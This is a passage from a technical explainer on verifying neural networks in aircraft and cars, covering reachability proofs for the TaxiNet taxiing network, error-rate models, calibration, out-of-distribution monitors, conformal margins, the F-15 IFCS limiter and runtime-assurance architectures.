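1. Collect 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30° off its heading.
2. Train a generator, a network that produces an image from four numbers. Two are the position and heading. The other two stand for remaining differences, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. During training, a second network tries to tell generated images from X-Plane images, and the generator learns to fool it.
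3. Join the generator to the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
4. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree, and use a solver to find the lowest and highest steering angle possible in each cell.
5. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next, and repeat.

The analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, if it starts anywhere between them with a reasonably small heading error. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards. For all starting points on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the set of reachable cells shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centre, and the aircraft then stays there. This is stronger and more useful than boundedness alone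 because it shows where the aircraft will settle and by when.

The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. One version of the generator drew only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the runway. The team chose a better version and measured the distance from each training image to the closest image that version could generate. A distance of 1 equals one pixel changing from black to white. This comparison can reveal missing views of the simulated runway, but not missing weather or lighting, because the training images came from the same simulator. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme values often produced flawed images.

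Zakrzewski's fuel-gauge analysis had the same structure, but engineers could build its sensor model from known physics and check it against each sensor. A learned generator gives them less to check, because its two extra inputs have no physical meaning. The fuel gauge was also easier to analyze because its reading did not change the amount of fuel in the tank.

### Overestimates that grow with time

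Everett explains that overestimates compound in a closed loop because loose bounds at one step widen the range of inputs at the next. Suppose a position lies between 0 and 1 and the controller subtracts half of it, so the next position must lie between 0 and 0.5. A method that treats the position and the correction separately combines a position from 0 to 1 with a correction from −0.5 to 0 and gets −0.5 to 1, which is wider than the range it started with.

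In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found this problem in the taxiing analysis, along with extra error from rounding each result up to whole cells. They attached the equations of motion to the networks, which keeps each position linked to its own correction, and joined several time steps into one larger network. For the taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs.

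They also analysed an emergency braking system. Its networks include convolutional and transformer layers, and its generator has 24 times as many image outputs. Their method could prove some starting states safe, while the earlier method could not prove any.

### A table of errors instead of a camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake, so they did not have to model images. They calculated these rates from 11,108 images that Boeing supplied. The method works for a network of any size because the analysis does not use the network's weights.

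The researchers divided the aircraft's position, up to 8 metres from the centreline, into five classes and its heading, up to 35° either way, into three. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right. A program called a probabilistic model checker then combined these figures with a simple model of the controller and aircraft to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

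One route to failure takes two steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 0.26, the network gets the position right but reports that the aircraft points left. The controller turns the aircraft right, and in the model it moves to the right of the line, pointing right. With probability 0.339 × 0.107, or about 0.04, the network then reports that the aircraft is centred and pointing left. The controller turns it right again, and the aircraft exceeds the 35° limit. The chance of this sequence is about 0.9%.

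That figure partly reflects how coarse the model is, since three classes cover 70° of heading. It also depends on the assumption that position errors are independent of heading errors, and that errors at successive steps are independent of each other. Successive images are very similar, so the real chance of two errors in a row could be much higher.

Some entries in the table are zero. For example, TaxiNet did not output a rightward heading for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, but even if the images were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, leaving out the transitions that never occurred in their data. Within two hours, that calculation could handle at most four steps, whereas the version without intervals handled 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

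The probabilities hold only if the images represent operating conditions and those conditions do not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate tables for bright and dark images. For a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet was right 964 times in bright images and chose one wrong heading 44 times. In dark images, it was right 499 times and chose that wrong heading 621 times. A table from daytime images would therefore badly underestimate the risk at dusk.

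Engineers would prefer the generator for finding a worst case and the table for estimating a failure rate. Both methods replace a question about all images, which can't be answered, with one about a particular collection of images, and engineers then have to justify their choice of collection.

### From batch simulation to the aircraft

Engineers also test the closed loop directly. Larson and colleagues describe how NASA's F-15 software went through four levels of testing, each closer to real flight.

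In batch simulation, a computer ran scripted manoeuvres on a mathematical model of the aircraft. To check the effect of a sudden extreme command from the network, the team inserted one in each run, half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs.

Engineers ran the same test case in the original design software, in the C code generated from it, and finally on the flight processor connected to a simulation. The flight processor's results never exactly matched the earlier ones, because the aircraft's data link reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits. A 16-bit number can represent a range of 360° only in steps of about 0.005°.

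**A piloted simulator.** Pilots flew the failures from a cockpit in front of a projection screen and judged the handling.

After a flight, the team fed the pilot's recorded stick and pedal movements into the simulation. For the redesigned network with the stabilator locked, the simulated motion closely matched the aircraft's real motion.

A camera network can go through the same levels, but at each one the simulator must also supply images. The F-15 simulation had to produce a limited set of physical quantities, while TaxiNet takes 216,000 pixel values per image, which depend on sunlight, surface texture, the lens and the camera's electronics. A comparison with flight can expose a wrong aerodynamic coefficient because it changes the simulated motion. A mistake in how wet tarmac reflects light leaves the equations of motion correct and changes only the network's output. To find such mistakes,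 engineers would also have to render each flight as images and compare the network's outputs for the rendered and recorded versions.

### Measured gaps between image sources

Comparisons between simulators show that such differences matter. Besides the poor transfer from X-Plane, Bougacha and colleagues found that among detectors trained on a single source, the one trained on Google Earth images generally did best on images from the other sources. They attribute this to Google Earth's mix of satellite pictures and three-dimensional scenery. The first LARD dataset also includes real landing frames, which allow comparison with real cameras. The runway detector YOLO-RWY was tested separately on synthetic, ordinary real and difficult real images.

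Research on driving gives an idea of how large the gap between simulated and real images can be. In 2018 Yi-Hsuan Tsai and others trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, and scored them on how well the labelled areas overlapped the correct ones. A network trained on images from a video game scored 36.6% on real photographs, while the same design trained on real photographs scored 65.1%. Runways are simpler than streets, so these figures do not transfer directly.

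### Searching a simulator for failures

Search-based testing, like multilevel splitting, uses the results of earlier runs to choose new ones, but it is designed to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur.

Katz and colleagues cite a 2020 example that applied adaptive stress testing to the taxiing task. In this technique, an algorithm chooses a disturbance at every time step of a simulation and is rewarded for causing a failure but penalized for using unlikely disturbances. It found sequences of image noise that made the network steer the aircraft off the runway. The disturbances did not include skid marks or changes in light. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention VerifAI, another tool that searches for counterexamples. A system may still be unsafe even if such a search finds none.

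A search can also find failures that result from peculiarities of the simulator. Markus Borg, who led the 2018 review of aerospace methods, and his colleagues tested this in a study published in 2021. They searched for dangerous situations for a pedestrian detection system in two commercial driving simulators, varying the movements of the car and the pedestrian. The search found weaknesses in the system in both simulators. But when they ran the same scenarios in each, the safety violations and the motion of the cars and pedestrians differed noticeably. They recommended using more than one simulator.

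## Measuring confidence and detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

No set of simulators covers every condition an aircraft will meet. Engineers can prepare for the missing conditions with a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks during operation whether the system should rely on the network's input or output. Researchers built two such monitors for the IFCS, one that computed an error band around a network's output and another that checked whether incoming data resembled normal flight.

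### The Confidence Tool

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann describe a program that calculates an error band for the online-learning network of the second IFCS generation. NASA called the program the Confidence Tool.

The tool treats the weights as uncertain. Many slightly different sets of weights usually fit the data almost equally well, and Bayesian statistics can describe them all with a probability distribution. The distribution is narrow for a weight that the data determine closely and wide for one that they barely affect. Each set of weights would give a slightly different output, so a distribution over weights also gives a distribution over outputs. The standard formula, from a 1995 textbook by Christopher Bishop that the NASA team cited, is

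variance of the output = s² + gᵀA⁻¹g.

s² is the variance of the noise in the data, and g lists how much the output changes with each weight. A is a matrix with one row and one column per weight. It describes how sharply the training error, measured relative to the noise, rises as the weights move away from their best values. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correct value lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the output 95% of the time.

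A network with a single weight, y = wx, and ten training examples at x = 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 has A = 10/0.01 = 1,000. At x = 1 the variance is 0.01 + 0.001, which gives a band of ±0.21. At x = 10, far from the training data, the variance is 0.01 + 0.1, and the band widens to ±0.65.

Gupta and Schumann ran three simulations of an F-15 in which the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. When the aircraft was healthy, the network made only a small correction, and the confidence band around its output widened while the network adapted, then narrowed again. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time, and the corrections were much larger and the bands much wider. One of these angles brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and in that run the network's output made large oscillations inside a very wide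 band.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The band was narrow before the failure and widened sharply after it. When the pilot repeated the stick movements, the network was still adapting, but the band had become much narrower.

In these few simulations, the width of the band changed as engineers would hope, but the simulations do not establish that the band contains the correct value 95% of the time. Checking that would require counting how often it did so over many runs, and neither paper reports such a count. Rivals and Personnaz, who derived similar intervals by approximating a network with a linear function of its weights, stress how much the theory depends on its assumptions. The IFCS may not have met those assumptions, because successive errors in a flight are related and the learning rule did not simply fit past data as closely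 as possible.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, also suggest that the tool's output could be used to start and stop learning, and that a modified version might guarantee a maximum error for certification. A 95% band falls far short of such a guarantee, because at the network's 80 updates a second, four values a second would lie outside the band. Jacklin and colleagues warn that learning can settle on weights that are better than all similar ones but worse than some very different set. Because the matrix A describes only the neighbourhood of the weights that the network has reached, the tool can draw a narrow band around a poor answer.

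### Substitutes for the full matrix

Engineers can't use the same formula on an image network because A would be too large. A is the same size as the matrix used to compute the condition number, so for 25 million weights it would take up 2,500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The usual method of inverting a matrix takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width, so a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about six months to invert A.

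One solution is to apply the formula only to the last layer and treat all earlier weights as certain. Suppose the last layer combines 512 features of the image into one coordinate of a runway corner. It has 513 weights, including a constant, so its matrix has 263,169 entries. The list g is then the 512 features and a constant. But if the earlier layers turn a wet runway and a parallel road into the same features, the band will be equally narrow for both.

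Engineers can also train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. If five copies place a runway corner at pixels 411, 412, 412, 412 and 413, the standard deviation is 0.6 pixels. If they place it at 411, 412, 412, 413 and 432, the standard deviation is 8 pixels. Such an ensemble covers very different sets of weights, which the Confidence Tool could not do. Five copies take five times as much computing as one, and they may all give the same wrong answer because they were trained on the same images.

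Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, running the network many times on the same image and measuring how much the answers vary. With 50 runs per image, the fastest of the corner-finding networks that Valentin and colleagues tested would drop from 60 images a second to about one. The variation also depends on the share of neurons that engineers choose to switch off, so they need to check it against real errors.

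A network can also learn to estimate its own typical error, as the landing system of Balduzzi and colleagues did. This adds almost no computing time and works well for difficulties that occur in the training data, such as a distant runway that appears small. The network has had no examples of how large its errors become in conditions missing from that data.

### Calibration

Engineers can test these estimates by comparing them with the actual errors. An estimate is calibrated if answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time, or if a 95% band contains the correct value 95% of the time.

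A network that chooses between classes usually calculates its confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

Scores of 3 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway" give a confidence of 88% in "runway". Engineers check such figures by sorting the test images into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose the network has an average confidence of 95% on 600 images and gets 90% of them right, and has an average confidence of 70% on another 400 and gets 60% of those right. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

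In 2017 Chuan Guo and others found that many modern image networks were overconfident. They corrected most of this overconfidence by dividing every score by a single number, which they chose using separate images. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73% and leaves the answer unchanged.

A low calibration error has limited value for a monitor. A network that gives 90% confidence to every image and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but engineers cannot use its confidence to decide which images to reject. A network that is well calibrated in one set of conditions may also be poorly calibrated in another. Yaniv Ovadia and others compared several methods in 2019 on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, but it worsened least for ensembles. Dividing the scores by a number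 chosen on clean images left the network overconfident on heavily damaged ones.

### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar image

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the network was trained on. Softmax confidences cannot show this, because they always add up to 1 across the known classes. If the only classes are "runway" and "no runway", the network has to label a picture of static as one or the other.

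The confidence can also be very high. Training places a boundary between the examples of the two classes, and that boundary also divides all other possible images, including unfamiliar ones far from it. In a network of ReLUs, once an input has moved far enough in one direction, its scores grow in proportion to the distance. At ten times the distance, scores of 3 and 1 become 30 and 10, and the confidence rises from 88% to 99.9999998%. Matthias Hein and others proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, the confidence rises toward 100% in almost every direction.

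Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to camera images. But an unusual image can produce unusually large values inside the network. Input limits like those of NASA's coefficient network would not prevent this, because every pixel can be within its permitted range even when the whole image is unlike any in the training set.

### Detectors for flight data and for images

The second IFCS monitor was an early out-of-distribution detector. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, recorded 800 data points during 40 seconds of normal simulated flight. The data included Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and the differences between estimated and stored coefficients. An algorithm transformed the points and found the smallest sphere that enclosed them. The transformation let this boundary follow the shape of the original data.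 A new point outside the boundary counted as novel.

They tested the detector on two ten-second flights with a failure halfway through. In one, the left tail surface jammed at 3°, and in the other, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron. The novelty score rose to its highest values after each failure, and was higher for the damaged aileron, the more serious fault. Forty seconds of one flight is too little data to tell how often the alarm would sound in other healthy flights. Moving the boundary outwards would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more failures.

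The same calculation works poorly on raw pixels. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by ten steps moves the image a distance of 15 from the original, on the scale used for the robustness certificates. Adding a truck that covers 10 × 10 pixels of the runway and changes each value there by half the brightness range moves it only 8.7, so the harmless change produces the larger distance. Detectors for images need a better measure, and their designs derive it from different sources.

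Some methods inspect the image before the network processes it. The simplest calculate a few statistics, such as average brightness. Others use an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image raises an alarm.

Other detectors inspect the values inside the network. They may record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on training images, or measure the distance to the most similar training examples. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much each value normally varies:

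d² = (h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m),

where h lists the neurons' outputs for the new image, m their averages in training, and S how they vary together. An output that is 0.5 above average is unremarkable for a neuron with a standard deviation of 1 but very unusual for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

A detector can also work from the final output. It can reject answers with low softmax confidence, but this misses the confident errors described above. An alternative, the energy score, uses ln Σ exp(zⱼ), where a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as scores of 12 and 10, but ln Σ exp(zⱼ) is about 3.1 for the first pair and 12.1 for the second. For a runway detector, engineers can also check whether the predicted box has a plausible shape and whether it jumps between successive frames.

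Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, argue that only detectors that look at the input should count as out-of-distribution detectors. An odd pattern inside the network may come from an unfamiliar image or from a mistake on a familiar one. The distinction affects how engineers should test a detector. A network often handles unfamiliar images correctly and sometimes fails on familiar ones, so a detector that recognises every unfamiliar image may still predict errors poorly.

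### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on a small runway detector, YOLOv5-n. They started with 12,212 synthetic training images from the first LARD dataset. For training and validation, they used only the 64% that fell within the limits they had set for a landing approach. This gave them 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

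The first monitor checks the aircraft's distance, approach angles and attitude against those limits, assuming that other sensors measure them. It resembles the input limits in NASA's software, and engineers can verify its rules with conventional methods. The second calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The third examines the values in the detector's last layer before the output and rejects an answer if those values fall outside the ranges recorded during correct detections.

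The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. Dario and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images, and the last follows from them:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
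|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Last-layer values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| Position and attitude, plus last-layer values | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the wrong answers, which Dario and colleagues emphasise as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same share at random would have removed about 41% of the wrong answers. The error rate among accepted answers fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The image statistics were hardly better than chance at finding errors on these images, and adding them to the other two monitors did not lower the error rate among accepted answers.

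The results were different on damaged images, which the team made by applying five effects (brightness, fog, noise and two types of blur) at three strengths each. The strongest noise caused errors in 81.6% of images, and the check on image statistics rejected every image. The monitor of last-layer values caught errors in only 4.7% of images and missed them in 76.9%. However, the check on image statistics also rejected nearly every image with the mildest noise, even though the detector was still correct on 68% of them.

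The worst result came from the blur that imitates frosted glass. At medium strength, it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%. The check based on image statistics rejected 19.4% of these images, almost the same share as for undamaged ones, so it effectively failed to detect the blur. The four statistics can stay within their usual ranges even when the edges of the runway become unreliable.

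Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system. They damaged finished images with filters, which only roughly imitate weather. Bougacha and colleagues point out that X-Plane and Flight Simulator can control weather and lighting, so engineers could use them for more realistic tests.

### SMIRK, a safety cage for pedestrian braking

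In their 2018 review, Borg and colleagues recommended "safety cages", monitors that stop a network's output from taking effect when the input is unfamiliar. Borg's group later built one into SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. In 2023 the group published the code and a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component.

When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then checks whether the detection resembles the pedestrians in the training data. The car brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the autoencoder can reconstruct that part of the image well enough. This protects against braking at high speed for something that is not a person. The unfamiliar objects were simple geometric shapes, such as spheres and cones.

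The cage also makes SMIRK more likely to miss a real pedestrian, because it may reject one with an unusual outline as unfamiliar, and SMIRK then does not brake. That may be acceptable in a driver-assistance system, where the driver is still responsible for stopping, but a driverless car would need another way to respond to unfamiliar inputs.

The safety case concluded that the component was safe within its operational design domain, which the team had deliberately kept minimal. SMIRK is good evidence that engineers can write requirements for a safety cage, build it and fit it into a structured safety argument. It is much weaker evidence that an autoencoder can recognise unfamiliar objects on real roads, because those objects look far more like pedestrians than a cone does.

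### A guaranteed margin around the runway

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a network's answer so that the resulting range contains the truth with a chosen probability. The method requires n labelled images not used for training and a score that measures how wrong the network is on each. It does not require a distribution over the network's weights or a calibrated confidence.

The guarantee assumes that these images and the next one in operation are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new image is then equally likely to rank anywhere among all n + 1 scores. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n known scores is therefore at least

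k/(n + 1).

Engineers keep the chance of a miss below α by setting k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With n = 999 images and α = 5%, k is 950.

For a runway detector, the score can be the number of pixels by which the predicted box must grow on every side to contain the whole runway. Suppose the box spans pixels 500 to 560 horizontally and the runway spans 497 to 562. The box is 3 pixels short on the left and 2 on the right. If the box is no more than 3 pixels short at the top and bottom, the score is 3. Engineers calculate this score for all 999 images and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If the 950th score is 6, they enlarge every future box by 6 pixels on each side, and the enlarged box will contain the whole runway at least 95% of the time.

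Conformal prediction is useful in a landing system that crops the image to a box around the runway before looking for the runway's corners, because a box that is too small would cut some of them off. Andéol and others used the method for railway signals in 2023, and Zouzou, Ducoffe and others applied it to runway detection in 2025.

A larger box doesn't help if the detector misses the runway completely. Such an image has an infinite score, so if this happens in more than about 5% of the 999 images, no finite margin can give 95% coverage. The number of images also limits the guarantee. Since k cannot exceed n, guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a billion requires nearly a billion labelled images.

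The 95% is also an average over all images. A margin of 6 pixels covers about 40 metres at a distance of 6 kilometres but only about 2 metres at 280 metres, where the runway fills much more of the picture and errors in pixels may be larger. The boxes could therefore contain the runway 99% of the time from far away and much less often close to the threshold. Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating a separate margin for each distance band, if they have enough images in each.

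### When conditions shift

The proof no longer holds if the new images come from different conditions. Suppose 10% of landings take place in haze and none of the 999 images show it. In the worst case, the enlarged box never contains the whole runway in haze, and overall coverage falls to 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. The calculation does not show this drop, because the margin is still 6 pixels.

If engineers know how much more common each condition is in service than in their sample, they can weight the scores accordingly, as in importance sampling. Weighting cannot correct for a condition missing from the sample. Other versions widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after a run of successes. These need the correct answer soon after each prediction, which during a landing would have to come from another accurate source of position.

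Engineers can also screen images with an out-of-distribution detector and calculate a margin only for those it accepts. They must first run the 999 images through the same detector, because the accepted images may be easier or harder than the rest. The guarantee still does not cover unfamiliar images that the detector accepts, such as most of the frosted ones in the test by Dario and colleagues.

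## Limiters, backup systems and independent checks

Rejecting an image helps only if something else can then guide the aircraft. NASA had to plan for such a fallback in the second IFCS generation, which flew without conclusive proof of stability. The team limited the network's effect on the aircraft and kept a trusted controller ready to take over.

### How the F-15 flew with an unverified network

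Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS*, calls the design a "limited authority system". The learning algorithm was Class B software on a single processor, while the control laws were Class A software, a stricter grade, on four redundant channels. The network could only add corrections to the commands, and those corrections had to pass through safety limits in the flight control computers.

Larson and colleagues worried most about a "hardover", a failure in which the network suddenly gives an extreme command and holds it. The pilot required that disconnecting the network never disturb the aircraft by more than 0.5 g sideways or 2 g vertically, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity.

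The first protection was an envelope of permitted flight conditions. Before a test, the pilot selected one of two versions:

| Quantity | Narrow envelope | Wide envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | same |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | same |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | same |
| Sideslip angle | −5° to 5° | same |
| Bank angle | −90° to 90° | any |
| Roll rate | up to 75° a second | up to 300° a second |
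| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |

If any value left its range, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. In simulations, this was not enough. After a hardover in pitch, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not disconnect the network.

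The team therefore added a floating limiter, which checks how the network's command changes over time:

1. When the network engages, the software places a window around its command in each axis.
2. Inside the window, the command passes through unchanged, however fast it moves.
3. The window follows the command, but only at a slow, fixed drift rate.
4. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there. The edge keeps moving at the drift rate, a timer starts, and the network receives a signal to stop learning.
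5. If the command stays at the edge too long, the software disconnects the network. It also does so if the command exceeds a fixed outer limit.

As a simplified example, suppose the window extends 50 units either side of its centre, drifts by 90 units a second and lets the command stay at its edge for a tenth of a second. These values are close to some of NASA's pitch settings, where a unit is an angular acceleration of one degree per second squared. If a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 250, the limiter passes only 50. The edge then moves out by 9 units before the timer expires, so the aircraft never receives more than 59.

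The limiter reduced the peak of the pitch hardover from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with a canard fault, a hardover without the limiter loaded the forward fuselage to more than 200% of its design limit. With the limiter, the load stayed well below the team's maximum of 80%.

The settings were a compromise. A healthy aircraft needs almost no correction, so the window could drift very slowly at first. After a failure, the network needed room to make large corrections quickly, so the software raised the drift rate for three seconds and then changed it again. With the largest simulated failures, the limiter sometimes disconnected the network within a few computing cycles. Bosworth attributes the safety disconnections in the flights up to that point to very aggressive pilot inputs.

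The floating limiter does not check whether a command is correct, so a wrong command that is small or changes slowly can stay inside the window. The oscillations that pilots experienced with a locked stabilator developed while the limiter was active.

### Clamping inputs and clipping outputs

The pre-trained coefficient network needed only fixed input limits. Its software clamped each input to the trained range, so tests or proofs for that range covered every input the network could receive in flight. Clamping does not make the output correct outside that range, so an engineer still has to decide whether, for example, the coefficient for Mach 1.6 is close enough to use at Mach 1.7.

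Clipping limits an output in the same way. Mackall and colleagues recommend comparing the network's coefficients with their valid ranges. Suppose a coefficient must lie between 0.2 and 0.6 and its correct value is 0.3. If the network outputs 3, clipping reduces the value to 0.6 and the error from 2.7 to 0.3. An output of 0.55 passes unchanged, with an error of 0.25. Clipping therefore limits the error to the width of the valid range, which is useful only if the aircraft can tolerate an error that large.

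### The general pattern

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, though in aviation it is usually called runtime assurance. A complex component performs the task while a simpler, trusted component monitors it and takes over before the system becomes unsafe. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to work by Seto and others in 1998 and an article by Lui Sha in 2001.

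ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the pattern into requirements. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and it wrote the document mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Four trusted parts surround the complex function:

- An input manager checks incoming data. It can drop invalid values, limit them to their range or mark them as bad, and it compares related measurements with one another.
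- A safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- A switch passes on exactly one source of commands.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe after the switch.

The complex function can be a person. One of the standard's examples is the automatic system that prevents US Air Force F-16s from flying into the ground. The pilot is the untrusted function, and an autopilot takes over only when impact is imminent.

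F3269 allows the complex function to operate only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of conditions that the monitors cover, and R₁, R₂ and so on those that the recovery functions cover, the permitted conditions are

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

If a monitor works only in daylight and the recovery manoeuvre works only above 200 feet, the network may be used only in daylight above 200 feet, even if it performs perfectly at night.

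The trusted parts must also be developed as rigorously as the function demands. Aviation grades this rigour by design assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to E. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function would have needed level A, the parts that bound it need level A instead. Under the standard, designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, and they should set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

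### Switching in time

A monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. The F-15 that disconnected at 6 g, for example, still reached 10.5 g. F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second and pointing 20° away from the centreline moves sideways at 1.7 metres a second. If the monitor and switch take half a second, the aircraft drifts 0.9 metres sideways before the recovery function starts to brake. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 6.25 metres to stop, which carries it 2.1 metres further sideways. The monitor must therefore switch when the aircraft is still 3 metres from the edge. On a wet surface that halves the braking, this distance grows to 5.1 metres.

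To apply this rule, the monitor needs the aircraft's position, heading and speed, the delays, and the grip of the surface. If its position estimate can be wrong by 1 metre, it must switch 1 metre earlier. It also cannot take the position from the camera network it checks, because the network's errors would then affect the monitor too.

### What can be limited in perception

A steering command has a safe range, so software can clip it to that range. But if a camera network fails to detect a vehicle on the runway, there is no value to clip, and only another source of information can reveal the vehicle.

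Borg and colleagues discussed this problem with engineers from the Swedish vehicle industry. In their proposal, a safety cage that rejects an image hands control to a "safe-track" that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by traditional methods. They also cite a warning from Adler and others that each system may need its own cage, tailored to the failures that matter for that system. The proposal does not specify how the safe-track would detect a pedestrian or a runway when the network cannot.

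For obstacles, one answer is lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, pair a learned driving system with a conventional lidar detector. Geometry guarantees that the detector finds an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the network misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

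The guarantee also limits how fast the car can safely drive. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the lidar is certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high at 50 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 72 kilometres an hour (20 metres a second). The lidar is certain to detect an obstacle 0.4 metres high only once it is within 20 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 43 kilometres an hour.

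The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away. The detector also cannot identify an obstacle or determine whether it lies in the car's path, so the car sometimes brakes when it doesn't need to. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces needless braking by giving the safety layer the lane markings found by the network. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

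They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the lane markings are correct and come from a function independent of the network's obstacle detector. In their driving simulation, however, one network produced both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. An input that makes that network miss an obstacle could also distort its lane markings, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

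### Checks on a camera-based landing

Position estimates are easier to check than missed obstacles because the runway's shape is known. Four runway corners give eight pixel coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. Valentin and colleagues use the two spare measurements to look for faults. Their software finds the position and attitude that best fit the predicted corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the result with the predicted corners. The method comes from satellite navigation receivers, which use spare satellites to find a faulty one.

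The software divides each difference by the network's uncertainty estimate, squares the results and adds them. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing is wrong, the total exceeds 13.8 about once in 1,000 images, so a higher total suggests a fault.

A geometric check misses some faults because the network's output still looks like a plausible runway. On the LARD 2.0 images, if a network moved all four corners ten pixels to the left, the runway would appear as it would from an aircraft pointing about 0.6° further right. The output would also pass the check if the network detected a parallel runway of the same size instead of the correct one.

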